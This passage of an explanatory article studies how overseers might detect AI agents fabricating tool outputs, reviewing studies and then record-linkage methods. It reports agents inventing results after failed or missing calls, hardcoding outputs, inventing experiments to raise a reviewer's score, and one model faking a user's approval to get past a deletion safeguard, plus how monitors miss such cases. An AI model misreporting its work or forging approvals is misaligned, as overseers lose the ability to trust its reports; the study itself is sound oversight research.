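# Detecting fabricated tool outputs from AI agents by comparing records

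## What it means for an agent to fabricate a tool output

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls a tool, reads the result, decides what to do next, and at the end reports what it did. The tool may be a search engine, a database, a calculator or a command line on which the agent runs code. Ordinary software called the harness carries out the model's calls and returns the results. People now give agents jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, such as running experiments or reconciling accounts, and often read only the final report. Sometimes that report contains a log line, a measurement or a citation that no tool returned.

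An overseer, meaning the person, organisation or program that checks an agent's work, might catch fabricated outputs by comparing records. The same runs, people, works and values appear in many outputs, so an overseer who can link them can look for contradictions and for repetition that honest work could not produce. Whether this would succeed depends first on what agents fabricate.

Suppose an overseer asks an agent to train a small image classifier three times, with random seeds 1, 2 and 3, and to report the accuracy of each run. The agent writes a tool call, a short structured request to run the training script with seed 1. The harness runs the script and returns the tool output, an accuracy of 81.2%. The agent repeats this for seed 2 and gets 80.7%. The harness stores all the messages, calls and outputs in order as the agent's trace. The agent's closing message, its report, gives the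 three accuracies as 81.2%, 80.7% and 81.5%, but no tool output in the trace contains 81.5%.

### Four kinds of fabrication

Fabrication here means reporting as a tool output something that no tool returned. The 81.5% could have arisen in four ways:

- The agent made no call for seed 3 and wrote a number that looked right beside the other two.
- The agent made the call, the script timed out, and the agent filled the gap.
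- The call worked and returned 78.1%, and the agent reported 81.5%.
- The agent credited the figure to a source that does not exist, say a log file from a run that nobody carried out. Citations to papers that nobody wrote belong here too.

These fabrications leave different evidence. If the agent made no call, the call is missing from the trace. A failed call leaves an error message, and a misreported output leaves the true value a few lines above the false one. An invented source may leave nothing in the trace, so the overseer has to look elsewhere, such as in a directory listing or a library catalogue. Misattribution is closely related to these. The value is real but belongs to another run, as when seed 2's 80.7% is reported as the result for seed 3.

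The definition does not require that the agent intended to deceive. An overseer can see what a report contains and what the tools returned, but motive is much harder to establish, and for a language model it is not obvious what evidence would be enough. The 81.5% also misleads its reader just as much whatever caused it. Intent does matter for what the overseer should do next, since a fault in the harness needs a repair, while an agent that deliberately hid its fabrications would presumably try to evade the checks too.

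### When the agent makes no call

The no-call case shows why the definition should not include intent. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) re-scored 33,583 stored traces from 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Earlier scoring of such traces had compared the final answer with a reference text, but the reference texts described the task ("Event deleted") without containing the answer, so a confidently invented answer could match them.

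Gurram replaced this with a deterministic validator, a program that uses no language model and no human labels. Most of the simulated tools return the same value for the same arguments, so the program can recompute what an agent should have seen. The validator passes a trace only if the agent called the required tools, the executed arguments match the request, any change the task called for (such as a new appointment) took place, and the correct tool outputs support every value in the answer. To test the simulator, Gurram replayed 10,396 logged outputs and reproduced every one.

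Human judges agreed with the validator only moderately. Three annotators labelled 100 traces, of which the validator could score 85, and agreement came to 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That sounds bad for the validator until one looks at the 18 traces on which the two differed. The replayed outputs supported the validator in 16 of them and the annotators in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18 the agent had executed no tool and had simply described a plausible result, which the annotators, who saw only the task descriptions, accepted. One model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, scored 63.4% under a crude word-matching rule and 5.6% under the validator on the same 306 traces. It had executed no tool in 94% of them. (Gurram developed the validator while looking at some of the same data, which is a reason for mild caution about the exact figures.)

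Gurram used a simpler rule-based classifier to count fabrication for all 13 models. It flags a trace if the agent got no tool output but still stated a result that only a tool could have supplied. The counts cover only the 50 or 200 runs per model in which the experimenter planned to corrupt one argument of the first tool call. Rates ran from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. The corruption can't have had much effect on these rates, because there is nothing to corrupt when an agent makes no call.

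The main cause was a rule in the harness. If an agent wrote an action and a final answer in the same output, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the action. The answer then stated the result the agent had expected. Among the nine proprietary models, 462 of the 469 runs without a tool call in this part of the data followed this pattern. A different interface can change the behaviour considerably. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs under this harness and in 93.5% under the model's built-in function-calling format. The rates therefore describe a model together with a harness. Simulated tools do not seem to explain the rates, at least in a small pilot in which four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks both ways and fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

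On the 734 traces without a tool call, a language-model judge agreed with 96.4% of the classifier's fabrication flags (its precision). The classifier flagged 66.3% of the traces that the judge labelled as fabricated (its recall). The published rates are therefore lower bounds, and by the judge's labels Gemini-2.0-Flash fabricated in 65.5% of runs. The judge is itself a language model, however, and Gurram treats these figures as provisional until people have labelled the traces.

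The same study got discouraging results from a runtime monitor, which withheld the agent's answer after a second tool error or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool output. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of the answers and reduced the share of tasks answered wrongly from 55.8% to 32.8%, but withholding a third at random would have reduced it to 37.1%. Even this small advantage disappeared when the answers were re-scored with the validator. An unmonitored run had got 100 of the 186 withheld tasks wrong, whereas a random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong ones. The number check did worst, because it fired on list numbering and parts of dates. By the word-matching score, only 24% of its alarms were for wrong answers. The monitor also couldn't detect fabrication when the agent made no tool call, because there was no output to check the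 answer against.

All 13 models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and o3-mini, are old by now, so the 42.5% figure is not a forecast for current models. The harness fault and the weakness of reference texts depend less on the model.

In another experiment in this study, Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same task, but in one of them the first call was given a wrong but valid argument, such as Manchester in place of London. Wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% with the wrong argument. An agent that reports Manchester's temperature as London's has not fabricated a tool output, because a tool returned that number, but an overseer who compared the answer with someone else's record of London's weather would still find a contradiction.

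### When the call fails

An agent can also fabricate an answer after it calls a tool and gets nothing usable back. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 1,024 items. Each item asks for an exact value in a fictional internal system, such as a bank balance or a product's stock level. The harness forces a tool call, and every call returns the same useless result, so retrying can't help.

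Suppose a tool for looking up account balances returns the status "ok" but gives the balance as "#Zx!!". An honest agent reports that the value is unreadable. Another agent might refuse to answer, falsely claiming, for example, that it has no access to account balances. It might also pass the string on with a warning, or state a balance without a caveat, using either an invented figure such as $4,182.30 or the garbled string itself. Sethi and colleagues count both the false refusals and the unhedged assertions as dishonest.

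Sethi and colleagues' main figures cover the 688 items in which the tool was supposed to hold the requested value. With a prompt of the kind a company might deploy, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest answers to 14.10% of them. Nearly all the variation came from whether the tool signalled its failure. When the tool returned an explicit error, the rate was 0%. When it returned "ok", the rate was 45.3% for redacted values, 23.3% for corrupted values and 3.5% for results that broke off before the value appeared. They also read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions for handling a tool failure in any of them.

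A short added instruction cut the overall rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. It requires the agent to write a line before its answer declaring the retrieval OK or FAILED, and lists what counts as failure: an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder, unreadable text, or data of the wrong shape. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse. Instructions only to verify the result, with no failure state to declare, left rates of 4.51% and 6.54%. The same text helped less when added to the prompts of three real frameworks, leaving rates between 3.56% and 6.09%.

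The 45.3% includes answers that are not fabrication in the sense used here. For example, an agent that answers "[REDACTED]" is unhelpful, but it is repeating what the tool returned. Because every tool in the benchmark fails, the experiment also can't measure how often the instruction would make an agent report failure when the tool had worked. The tools were stubs, and the judge was a larger model from the same family. The researchers checked the judge against one person's labels on 30 items.

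The distinction between signalled and unsignalled failure is less clear in longer tasks. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 multi-step tasks with a real file system, real databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the share ending in what the paper calls fabrication ranged from 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated in 19% of runs. Even permission refusals, which are about as explicit as a failure can be, led to fabrication in 15.3% of runs. The agents had up to 20 steps and other places to look for the data, so they had more ways to go wrong than in a benchmark where the only honest option is to admit failure.

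The worst fault was truncated data, at 38.3%, though truncation was nearly harmless for Sethi and colleagues. The two studies seem to disagree because they use the word for different things. In Sethi's benchmark, the cut removes the value the user asked for, so the gap is obvious. Kaynar and colleagues returned half the rows of a table, which looks just like a shorter table. One agent added up the rows it had received and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the full table gave $48,750. The researchers call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts bad data on first contact and builds on it. When a partial or malformed result arrived, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

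That also explains why telling the agent never to invent a value had so little effect, since an agent cannot report a failure it has not noticed. The instruction lowered the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7% over all faults, but on truncated data the rate went from 38% to 40%. Removing the agent's written reasoning raised the overall rate to 25.6%, presumably because the agent would have noticed failures while reasoning.

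Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that checks the headline values of an answer against the tool outputs, recomputes sums and counts from the rows the agent retrieved, and sends doubtful answers back for one revision. A stronger language model also checks the run for other errors. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. This monitor did better than the one in Gurram's study, probably in large part because it allows a revision, so a false alarm leads to a second attempt instead of the loss of the answer. An earlier version only asked a language model whether the answer was a fabrication. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

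On truncated data, the full monitor achieved only a drop from 38.3% to 32.1%. The $32,000 is a correct sum of what the tool returned, so comparing the report with the trace reveals no discrepancy. It is not a fabrication by the definition used here, though Kaynar and colleagues include it because they count any wrong or unsupported value asserted as fact. A second run that read the whole table would expose the error, but it would also make the agent appear to have lied when it had invented nothing.

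### Invented experiments

In the experiments so far, the invented item is usually a single value, but research agents have also invented whole data files. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the computational results of 30 physics papers from each paper's text alone. The best agent scored 34%, and none reproduced a paper from start to finish. In several tasks, the agent wrote plausible simulation code that crashed or would not converge, then produced the required data files from simplified formulas or hardcoded numbers. The files had the right format and gave little sign of where they came from.

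One task required a standard simulation of interacting quantum particles. The agent's program had all the expected parts, but the scripts that made the figures bypassed the simulation and plotted exponential curves with hardcoded constants. Some of the resulting values were wrong by orders of magnitude. The instructions explicitly forbade hardcoded outputs, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that agents follow early instructions less closely as a run gets longer. They don't report how often this kind of fabrication happens.

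*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes something similar at the writing stage. Its system takes a published machine-learning paper, tries to improve on the method, and writes up the result. An AI reviewer then comments on the draft. When the reviewer complained of too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one component of a method to see how much it contributed), the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up.

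Miyai and colleagues told the agent in capital letters not to invent data or results. It still tended to invent them until they also gave it a well-organised summary of the real results, which helped more than the prohibition. Even then, two of the three finished papers they examined closely described auxiliary experiments that had never taken place. These experiments appeared in the ablation and analysis sections, which human readers are least likely to check. A reviewer who has only the manuscript cannot find the fabrications, and the researchers conclude that someone must check the actual result files.

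### What is known about current models

Most of the models in these experiments are well behind the frontier, and developers publish little directly comparable data. The closest figure is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. A classifier looked for training episodes in which the model's final summary of its work contradicted what it did. It flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same environments. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rate is probably higher. The category is also broader than fabricated tool outputs, since it would include an agent that falsely claims to have finished a job. If the Mythos 5.1 rate carried over from training to ordinary use, which nobody has shown, a million tasks would produce about 1,800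 clear-cut cases.

The card also describes single incidents from Anthropic's internal use, each of a kind found in fewer than one in ten thousand monitored completions. In one, the model was asked to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It reported that a user, whose name it had made up, had congratulated it, and it reset the counter. In another, a safeguard required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Neither invention is strictly a tool output. The quotation is more troubling because the safeguard consisted of a record that the agent could write itself.

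Fabrication appears to have become rarer in the best models, though the available figures don't show by how much. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, notes that earlier models often wrote out both the tool call and the tool's reply themselves, as if a database had answered. Mythos Preview instead stated that it lacked the tool. It scored 84.8% on tests of this kind, against 61.8% for the best earlier model. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, but that figure covers far more than fabrication. Even newer models have since been released, including the two in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

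### The argument for comparing records

In nearly all this work the checker compared one answer with one trace, or with a correct result known in advance. That suffices to show that agents fabricate. It does not show that an overseer who lacks the correct result, and perhaps the full trace, could detect fabrication by setting many outputs side by side. The case for doing so needs six premises:

1. An overseer can link records that are about the same thing.
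2. Invented outputs contradict other records, or repeat them too closely.
3. Such a conflict indicates fabrication and not honest error.
4. Some of the records lie beyond the agent's reach.
5. The overseer can afford the false alarms.
6. Agents do not learn to pass the checks.

The invented 81.5% appears in the report under "seed 3", but the log of the machine that runs the jobs may list only job numbers and start times. The overseer can't compare the two records until they know which job, if any, was seed 3.

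Even when a report can be linked to other records, comparing them reveals a fabrication only if it leaves detectable evidence. For example, the job log might show two runs where the report describes three, or the third run's training curve might match the second's to the last decimal place. A single invented number that falls between its neighbours may not contradict any record.

A conflict between records doesn't always mean that an agent fabricated something. The agent that summed half a table and the agent that reported Manchester's weather would both contradict other records, but neither made anything up. An overseer who treats every conflict as fabrication will wrongly accuse agents like these. That may not matter much if the aim is only to find unreliable results, but it matters a great deal if a flag leads to retraining the agent or discarding its other work.

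The fourth premise is needed because an agent can make its records agree. If the same agent writes the report, the data file and the log, it can put the same false number in all three, so their agreement doesn't prove that the number is correct. The overseer needs a record that the agent could not write or alter, such as the harness's own log or a signed receipt for each call.

False alarms are a bigger problem when fabrication is rare. A number check that flags dates and list numbering is a nuisance when a third of all reports contain fabrications, but when only one in several hundred does, almost every alarm may be false, and people stop reading them.

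The last premise is that a consistency check used in an agent's training could reward not only honest reports but also inventions that agree with one another. Something similar happened in the experiment with the AI reviewer, where invented ablation studies raised the paper's score although nobody had set out to reward invention.

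## Deciding whether two records are about the same thing

Suppose the job log has the line "job 4471, started 14:02, exit code 1". A job that ended in an error shouldn't have produced an accuracy, so this line contradicts the 81.5% reported for seed 3, but only if job 4471 was the seed 3 run. Statisticians call deciding whether two records are about the same thing "record linkage" or "entity resolution". They have worked on it since the 1940s, mostly with records of people. For example, a census office must decide whether two entries with slightly different names and addresses are the same person.

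*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes a pipeline that puts records into a common format, picks out the pairs worth comparing, decides which pairs match, and merges the matches. Agents' reports need an extra step at the start because much of their content is prose.

### From prose to pairs

An overseer's software must first extract the things a report mentions. For example, it turns the sentence "The third run (seed 3) reached 81.5% on the test set" into a record with the fields run, metric and value. It then normalises equivalent values to the same form, so that "81.5%" matches "0.815" and, in an address, "Main St W" matches "Main Street West". Mistakes at this stage are hard to undo. If the software records a validation accuracy as a test accuracy, all later comparisons use the wrong number.

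The next problem is the number of pairs. A thousand records make 499,500 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion. Blocking reduces the work by comparing only pairs that share something, such as a surname or a date. Splink, a free program from analysts at the UK Ministry of Justice, works this way. Users have linked people, companies, financial transactions and court cases with it, according to Real World Data Science (2023).

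A single blocking rule usually misses too many true matches, so Splink's *Choosing blocking rules to optimise runtime* recommends using between three and ten. The program compares every pair of records that meets at least one rule. If one rule requires the same first name and date of birth, and another requires the same email address, the rules miss a true match only when the two records differ in email address and also in first name or date of birth.

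A pair that meets none of the blocking rules never gets a score, however obvious the match. How often this happens depends on the data. In *CaRL-EM*, Guo, Klein and Huang (2026) searched for the ten most likely candidates for each record in sets of products, citations and films, and kept between 94.9% and nearly 100% of the true matches. Common values cause the opposite problem, because they produce too many pairs. If 10,000 records share a city and a first initial, that block alone has 49,995,000 pairs, more than double what Splink's guide suggests for a laptop. An overseer who blocked on file names would have this problem with a common name like "results.json".

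### Scoring a pair

In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the model that Splink and many other tools still use. It gives each field two probabilities. m is the probability that the field agrees if both records are about the same thing, and u is the probability that it agrees if they are about different things. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. Two records of one person nearly always have the same date of birth, so m might be 0.98 for that field, with typing errors causing the rest to disagree. Two different people have the same sex about half the time, so u is about 0.5 for sex, and agreement on it is only weak evidence that two records are about the same person.

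The match weight of a field is log2(m/u) if the field agrees and log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)) if it disagrees. A weight of 1 doubles the odds of a match and a weight of −1 halves them. The total weight w is the sum of these weights and log2 of the prior odds, which are the odds of a match before anyone compares the fields. The probability of a match is 2^w/(1 + 2^w).

Suppose two reports each cite a paper, and the overseer wants to know whether it is the same paper. The prior odds are one in a million, a weight of −19.9, and the fields have these values:

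| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.95 | 0.00001 | +16.5 | −4.3 |
| Year | 0.98 | 0.05 | +4.3 | −5.6 |
| Author | 0.9 | 0.001 | +9.8 | −3.3 |

If the title and year agree, the total so far is −19.9 + 16.5 + 4.3 = 0.9. If the authors agree too, it rises to 10.7, and the probability of a match is 99.9%. If the authors disagree, it falls to −2.4, and the probability is about 16%.

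The probability is only 16% because most pairs that agree on title and year but not on author do so by coincidence. A billion pairs with these prior odds contain about 1,000 true matches, of which about 93 show this pattern (1,000 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.1). About 500 non-matching pairs also show it, so only 93 of the 593 are matches. The result is very sensitive to u for the title. A value of 0.00001 might suit a catalogue with many papers called "Editorial" or "Introduction". If titles coincided a hundred times less often, the probability would be 95%.

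Adding the weights is correct only if the fields are independent, both among matches and among non-matches. Suppose all the papers come from a journal that publishes one volume a year, and someone adds the volume number as a fourth field with the same m and u as the year. Once the years agree, agreement on the volume is no further evidence, but the model adds another 4.3, which raises the 16% to 79%. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* includes a warning about this problem, with a city and its postcode as the example. Agents' outputs probably contain many dependent fields. A folder name, a file name and a plot title may all come from one string in a script, so agreement on all three is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

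The model also scores each pair separately. As *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020) points out, two matches that exclude each other often get probabilities that add up to more than one. Seed 3 might match job 4471 with a probability of 0.8 and job 4472 with a probability of 0.7, although seed 3 was a single job. One remedy is to choose the best one-to-one assignment over all the pairs, if no job appears in the log twice.

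### Two thresholds, with a person in between

Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds to turn the weights into decisions. Pairs above the upper threshold are links, pairs below the lower threshold are non-links, and a person reviews the rest. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) describes how to set the thresholds from the error rates that the user will tolerate. The user lists every pattern of agreement from the highest weight to the lowest. They add up the patterns' probabilities among non-matches from the top down until the total reaches the tolerated rate of false links, and put the upper threshold there. They then add up the probabilities among matches from the bottom up until the total reaches the tolerated rate of missed links, and put the lower threshold there. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same two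 error rates leaves fewer pairs undecided.

In the citation example, the user might link pairs that agree on all three fields and send pairs that agree on the title and only one other field to a person for review. Out of the billion pairs, the software links 838 of the 1,000 true matches and at most one or two false ones. The person reviews about 620 pairs, of which 110 are matches. The remaining 52 matches are missed. Of these, 44 agree on year and author but have different titles, perhaps because an agent paraphrased the title, and finding them would mean reading through 50,000 pairs that agree by coincidence.

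In practice, users rarely know m and u well enough to trust such sums. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls the choice of thresholds subjective, because people choose them by reading pairs of records or by trying several values and comparing the results.

Reading pairs is also expensive. Schnell and Weiand (2026), in *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, used Splink to simulate links between Germany's population register and other official registers, for a synthetic population of 80 million. Even in a favourable scenario, where 90% of records carried a shared ID number and the rest had to be matched on name, date of birth and sex, Splink missed about 450,000 links in one register. Resolving them at 15 minutes each would take 66 people a year (112,500 hours) and cost about €3.63 million.

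The doubtful pairs are some of the most valuable to an overseer looking for fabrications. An agent may well have made up a citation that has a real title, the right year and the wrong author. The model gives this citation a 16% chance of being the same paper as the real one, so a user with a single threshold at 50% would treat them as different papers and never see a contradiction. This problem is general, because linking treats disagreement as evidence that two records are about different things, while a consistency check needs records that disagree about the same thing.

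The overseer can use some fields to link two records and others to check whether they agree. This is easy for a training run, where the overseer can link on the job number, seed and start time, and keep the accuracy for checking. A citation has so few fields that the author field may have to be used for both linking and checking, in which case a person has to compare the two records.

### Estimating m and u without labelled pairs

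Overseers will seldom have a list of true matches to calculate m and u from. Splink's *Specifying and estimating a linkage model* shows how to work without one. The u values are easy to estimate because nearly all random pairs are non-matches, so the share of random pairs that agree on a field is close to its u. To estimate the prior, the user writes a few strict rules, counts the pairs that meet them, and guesses what share of all matches the rules find. In the tutorial's set of 1,000 invented records, a guess of 70% gives a prior of one match in 336 pairs.

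Estimating m requires some idea of which pairs are matches. The usual method, expectation-maximisation, starts from guessed values, calculates each pair's probability of being a match, re-estimates m from the pairs weighted by those probabilities, and repeats until the values settle. In the tutorial this takes 11 or 12 rounds. To save computing time, the first pass uses only pairs with identical names, so it can't estimate m for names. Another pass, on pairs with the same date of birth, estimates m for names.

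For an overseer, m would largely measure how accurately an agent copies a title or a run number into its report. Because m presumably differs between agents, values estimated for one may not suit another.

Agreement on a common value should also count for less than agreement on a rare one. The medical database MEDLINE has 15,980 publications by a "J. Lee", according to a count cited by Binette and Steorts, so that name on two papers is weak evidence that they share an author. Splink can adjust the weights for this. It can also find records with too little detail to link, such as just "John Smith", by scoring each record against itself. If a record falls short of the threshold when compared with itself, no other record will reach it. In the tutorial, 1.3% of records fail this test at a threshold of 98.6%. An overseer could run the same test on agents' reports to see how many of their claims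 are too vague to check.

### Probabilistic tools and language models

Researchers usually compare matchers by F1, a score that is high only when both precision (the share of links that are right) and recall (the share of true matches found) are high. On clean records with several fields, the 1969 model is still very good. In Schnell and Weiand's simulation, average precision stayed above 99.9% even without a shared ID number. Average recall was 99.3% with eight fields and few errors, and 90.8% with only four fields and many errors. They set up the linkage to avoid false links, as is normal in German official statistics, so most linkage errors were missed links.

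Agents' outputs are messier than population registers. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, compared Splink with two tools that use language models. EnsembleLink converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, and uses the embeddings and shared character sequences to find candidates. A mixture of small language models and string comparisons then ranks the candidates. The other tool, fuzzylink, has a commercial model (here GPT-5.2) label some of the pairs and learns from the labels. The F1 scores, in per cent, were:

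| Task | Splink | EnsembleLink | fuzzylink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly papers | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| Scholarly papers with heavy added noise | 95.4 | 98.1 | 96.7 |
| Companies | 81.1 | 87.6 | 94.9 |
| Products, whole tables | 38.2 | 67.1 | 70.4 |
| Names in six languages to English | 3.7 | 75.9 | 66.6 |
| Summaries of bills to the bills' text | 0.1 | 94.8 | 95.5 |

Splink fails in the last two rows because it compares spelling. "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97 on the usual string similarity scale, while "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50. The same weakness would affect an overseer, since "run_12" and "run_13" differ by one character but are different runs. The failure on paragraphs is expected because Splink's developers say they did not design it for a single column of free text. The fuzzylink scores are somewhat inflated because GPT-5.2 could label pairs from the test data. When Dasanaike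 trained fuzzylink on separate data, its score on names across languages fell from 66.6% to 49.3%.

Dasanaike's appendix also reports how often the tools linked product records that had no counterpart in the other table, which matters more for fabrication than any of these scores. These records should have been left unlinked. In the two tables that contained them, EnsembleLink linked 73% and 53% of them, Splink linked 60% and 55%, and fuzzylink linked 3% and 8%. An invented run or paper also has no counterpart, so a matcher that attaches it to the nearest real one could make the invention look like a dispute over details, or hide it altogether. The problem is smaller when records are clean and complete. On a voter list from which Dasanaike had removed the true matches, the tools linked between 1% and 9% of the records left without a counterpart.

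Language models are also better than hand-written rules at using conflicting details. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) collected 755,540 pairs of records from sources such as sanctions lists and company registers, and tested matchers on samples of up to 10,000 pairs. The rule-based matcher that the database's maintainers had used reached an F1 of 91.3%, and GPT-4o reached 99.0%. The gap is larger than it looks, because most of the pairs were matches and a program that called every pair a match would have scored 87%. In one case, the rule-based matcher gave a score of 0.98 to two men with the same name on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, although they had different ID numbers and fathers.

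The language models made different errors. They missed matches between records in different alphabets, and rejected true matches because a date or an ID number was off by one. Smith and colleagues' prompt told the model to look for conflicts and to call two records the same only if it found none. That is sensible for sanctions screening, but an overseer who used the same prompt would discard the contradictory pairs that the consistency check was supposed to find.

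A matcher may not do as well on new kinds of data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, fine-tuned models on one dataset and tested them on others. Models that embedded each record separately and then compared the embeddings averaged an F1 of 30.3%. Models that read both records together reached 64.9% if they ended in a classifier and 73.8% if they generated the answer as text. EnsembleLink's design fits these results, since it uses embeddings mainly to find candidates and then has other models read the pairs.

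Zhang and colleagues also found that a larger model can be worse. In one dataset of films, different films almost never shared a title in the training data but often did in the test data. The classifiers' precision fell from 96.9% to 76.4% as their size grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, because the larger ones relied more on the title. The drop disappeared when the researchers rebalanced the data. A matcher trained on projects with distinctive run names would presumably make the same mistake in a project where half the runs are called "baseline".

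Fees and computing time need not rule these methods out. Dasanaike paid about $245 in fees to run fuzzylink on all the benchmarks. EnsembleLink runs on the user's own machine and linked 1,000 records to a million others in about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model took 4.7 hours to read a million pairs. Comparing a million pairs using embeddings, which the software can compute once and reuse, took under three minutes when each record had 100 candidates.

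Another way to save money is to call the larger model only for hard cases. Guo and colleagues trained a small controller to decide when to call it. It reached an average F1 of 76.1% on seven datasets, compared with 85.6% for a matcher trained separately on each, at about 6% of the cost. Whether the nine-point gap matters depends on how the overseer uses the links.

### From links to clusters

A single run may appear in a report, a results file, a log and a plot, so the overseer has to group linked pairs into clusters. Splink puts all connected records in the same cluster, so if A links to B and B links to C, A and C end up together even if comparing them directly gave "not a match". *Transforming Pairwise Duplicates to Entity Clusters for High-quality Duplicate Detection* (2019) identifies ignoring such negative results as a possible cause of many errors.

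Suppose two experiments each have a run with seed 2. One run reached 80.7% and the other 76.3%, and each appears correctly in four records. If the matcher wrongly links one record from each run, perhaps because two plots are both titled "Accuracy, seed 2", all eight records merge into one cluster. Each of the four records with 80.7% then seems to contradict each of the four with 76.3%, so this one mistake shows the overseer 16 contradictions, which look like overwhelming evidence against the agent.

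A missed link, by contrast, can hide a fabrication. If the report's seed 3 is never linked to the failed job 4471, neither cluster contains a contradiction, and the invented 81.5% goes unnoticed. An overseer who moves the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

*Identifying “problematic” record linkage clusters using graph measures* reports a set of simulations in which between 0.7% and 1.5% of clusters with at least three records contained a false link. Small error rates add up over a report. If checking a report takes ten links and 99.9% of links are correct, about one honest report in a hundred will involve a false link, though not every false link produces a contradiction.

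The shape of a cluster can reveal such errors. Splink's *Graph metrics* recommends looking for bridges, which are links whose removal would split a cluster in two. The false link between the plots is a bridge between two groups whose members all link to one another. The merged cluster also has only 13 of the 28 possible links among its eight records. A low share can also mean that the matcher missed some links, and Splink's guide cautions that such measures are rarely conclusive on their own. Still, an overseer could reasonably check every bridge in a cluster before accusing an agent. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) explores another approach, in which a language model sorts several records into groups at once, so it can consider the conflict between A and C as well as the links through B.

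### Identifiers, vague names and changing values

All these accuracy figures come from records of things such as people, companies, products and texts, and agents' accounts of their own work could be easier or harder to link. They are easier to link when they include exact identifiers, which computers give to many things. A publication may have a DOI, a permanent number that publishers register for it. A file has a hash, a short string computed from its contents that changes if the contents change. A job has a run number. For a perfect identifier, m is 1 and u is 0, and linking only requires looking it up. If the harness gives every tool call a number and the agent has to cite that number beside each result, the overseer hardly needs a statistical model. The premise that an overseer can link records is therefore strongest for overseers who control the harness and weakest for those who have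 only a finished report.

In Schnell and Weiand's simulation, giving 90% of records a shared ID number cut missed links by only about 80%, because the records without a number were disproportionately those with errors in other fields. A similar problem seems likely with agents, since careful reports include run numbers and the claims without them may be the ones that most need checking.

Ordinary software is a better tool than a language model for comparing identifiers. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), a language model and a rule-based program each judged whether 2,194 pairs of product listings matched. The model got 67 pairs wrong that the program got right, including cases in which it gave too little weight to an identical product code. The researchers then told the model to give priority to such codes, which corrected 28 of the 67 errors and introduced an error in only one of 50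 control cases. On the full set, however, the model did worse with this guidance and some worked examples than without them. Its recall fell from 90.2% to 84.6% because it relied too heavily on codes. Software can compare identifiers exactly and leave only the remaining records to a model, much as Schnell and Weiand ran an exact match before they used Splink.

The agent writes the identifiers in its report, so they can be wrong too. An invented DOI may lead nowhere or to someone else's paper. An agent that reports seed 2's accuracy as seed 3's may also copy seed 2's job number. The accuracy then matches the log for that job, and only the seed label is wrong.

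Many claims have no identifier. "The baseline run" and "an earlier experiment" could refer to many things, and language-model matchers tend to miss matches when records are this sparse, according to *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026). Placeholder names can cause the opposite error. If every project has a "results.json" and every sample database has a customer called John Doe, a shared name is almost worthless as evidence, and a matcher that ignores how common the name is will merge unrelated records.

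Values can also change between two queries that agents report honestly. One agent asks for a product's stock level at 9:00 and reports 14, while another asks at 10:30 and reports 11. If stock level is one of the fields used for linking, the change lowers m and may cause a missed link. Schnell and Weiand found this effect when people moved or married. Registers that nobody updated had between 34% and 62% more missed links than up-to-date registers, depending on the fields available. If the records are linked by product code instead, they join correctly but then appear to contradict each other. The overseer has to treat "stock at 9:00" and "stock at 10:30" as different things, which is possible only if the harness recorded when each query ran.

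## Contradiction, impossible reuse and coincidence

The second premise holds only if invented outputs contradict other records or repeat them too closely. Whether they do depends on constraints, which are rules that genuine records always or nearly always satisfy.

### Six constraints and their assumptions

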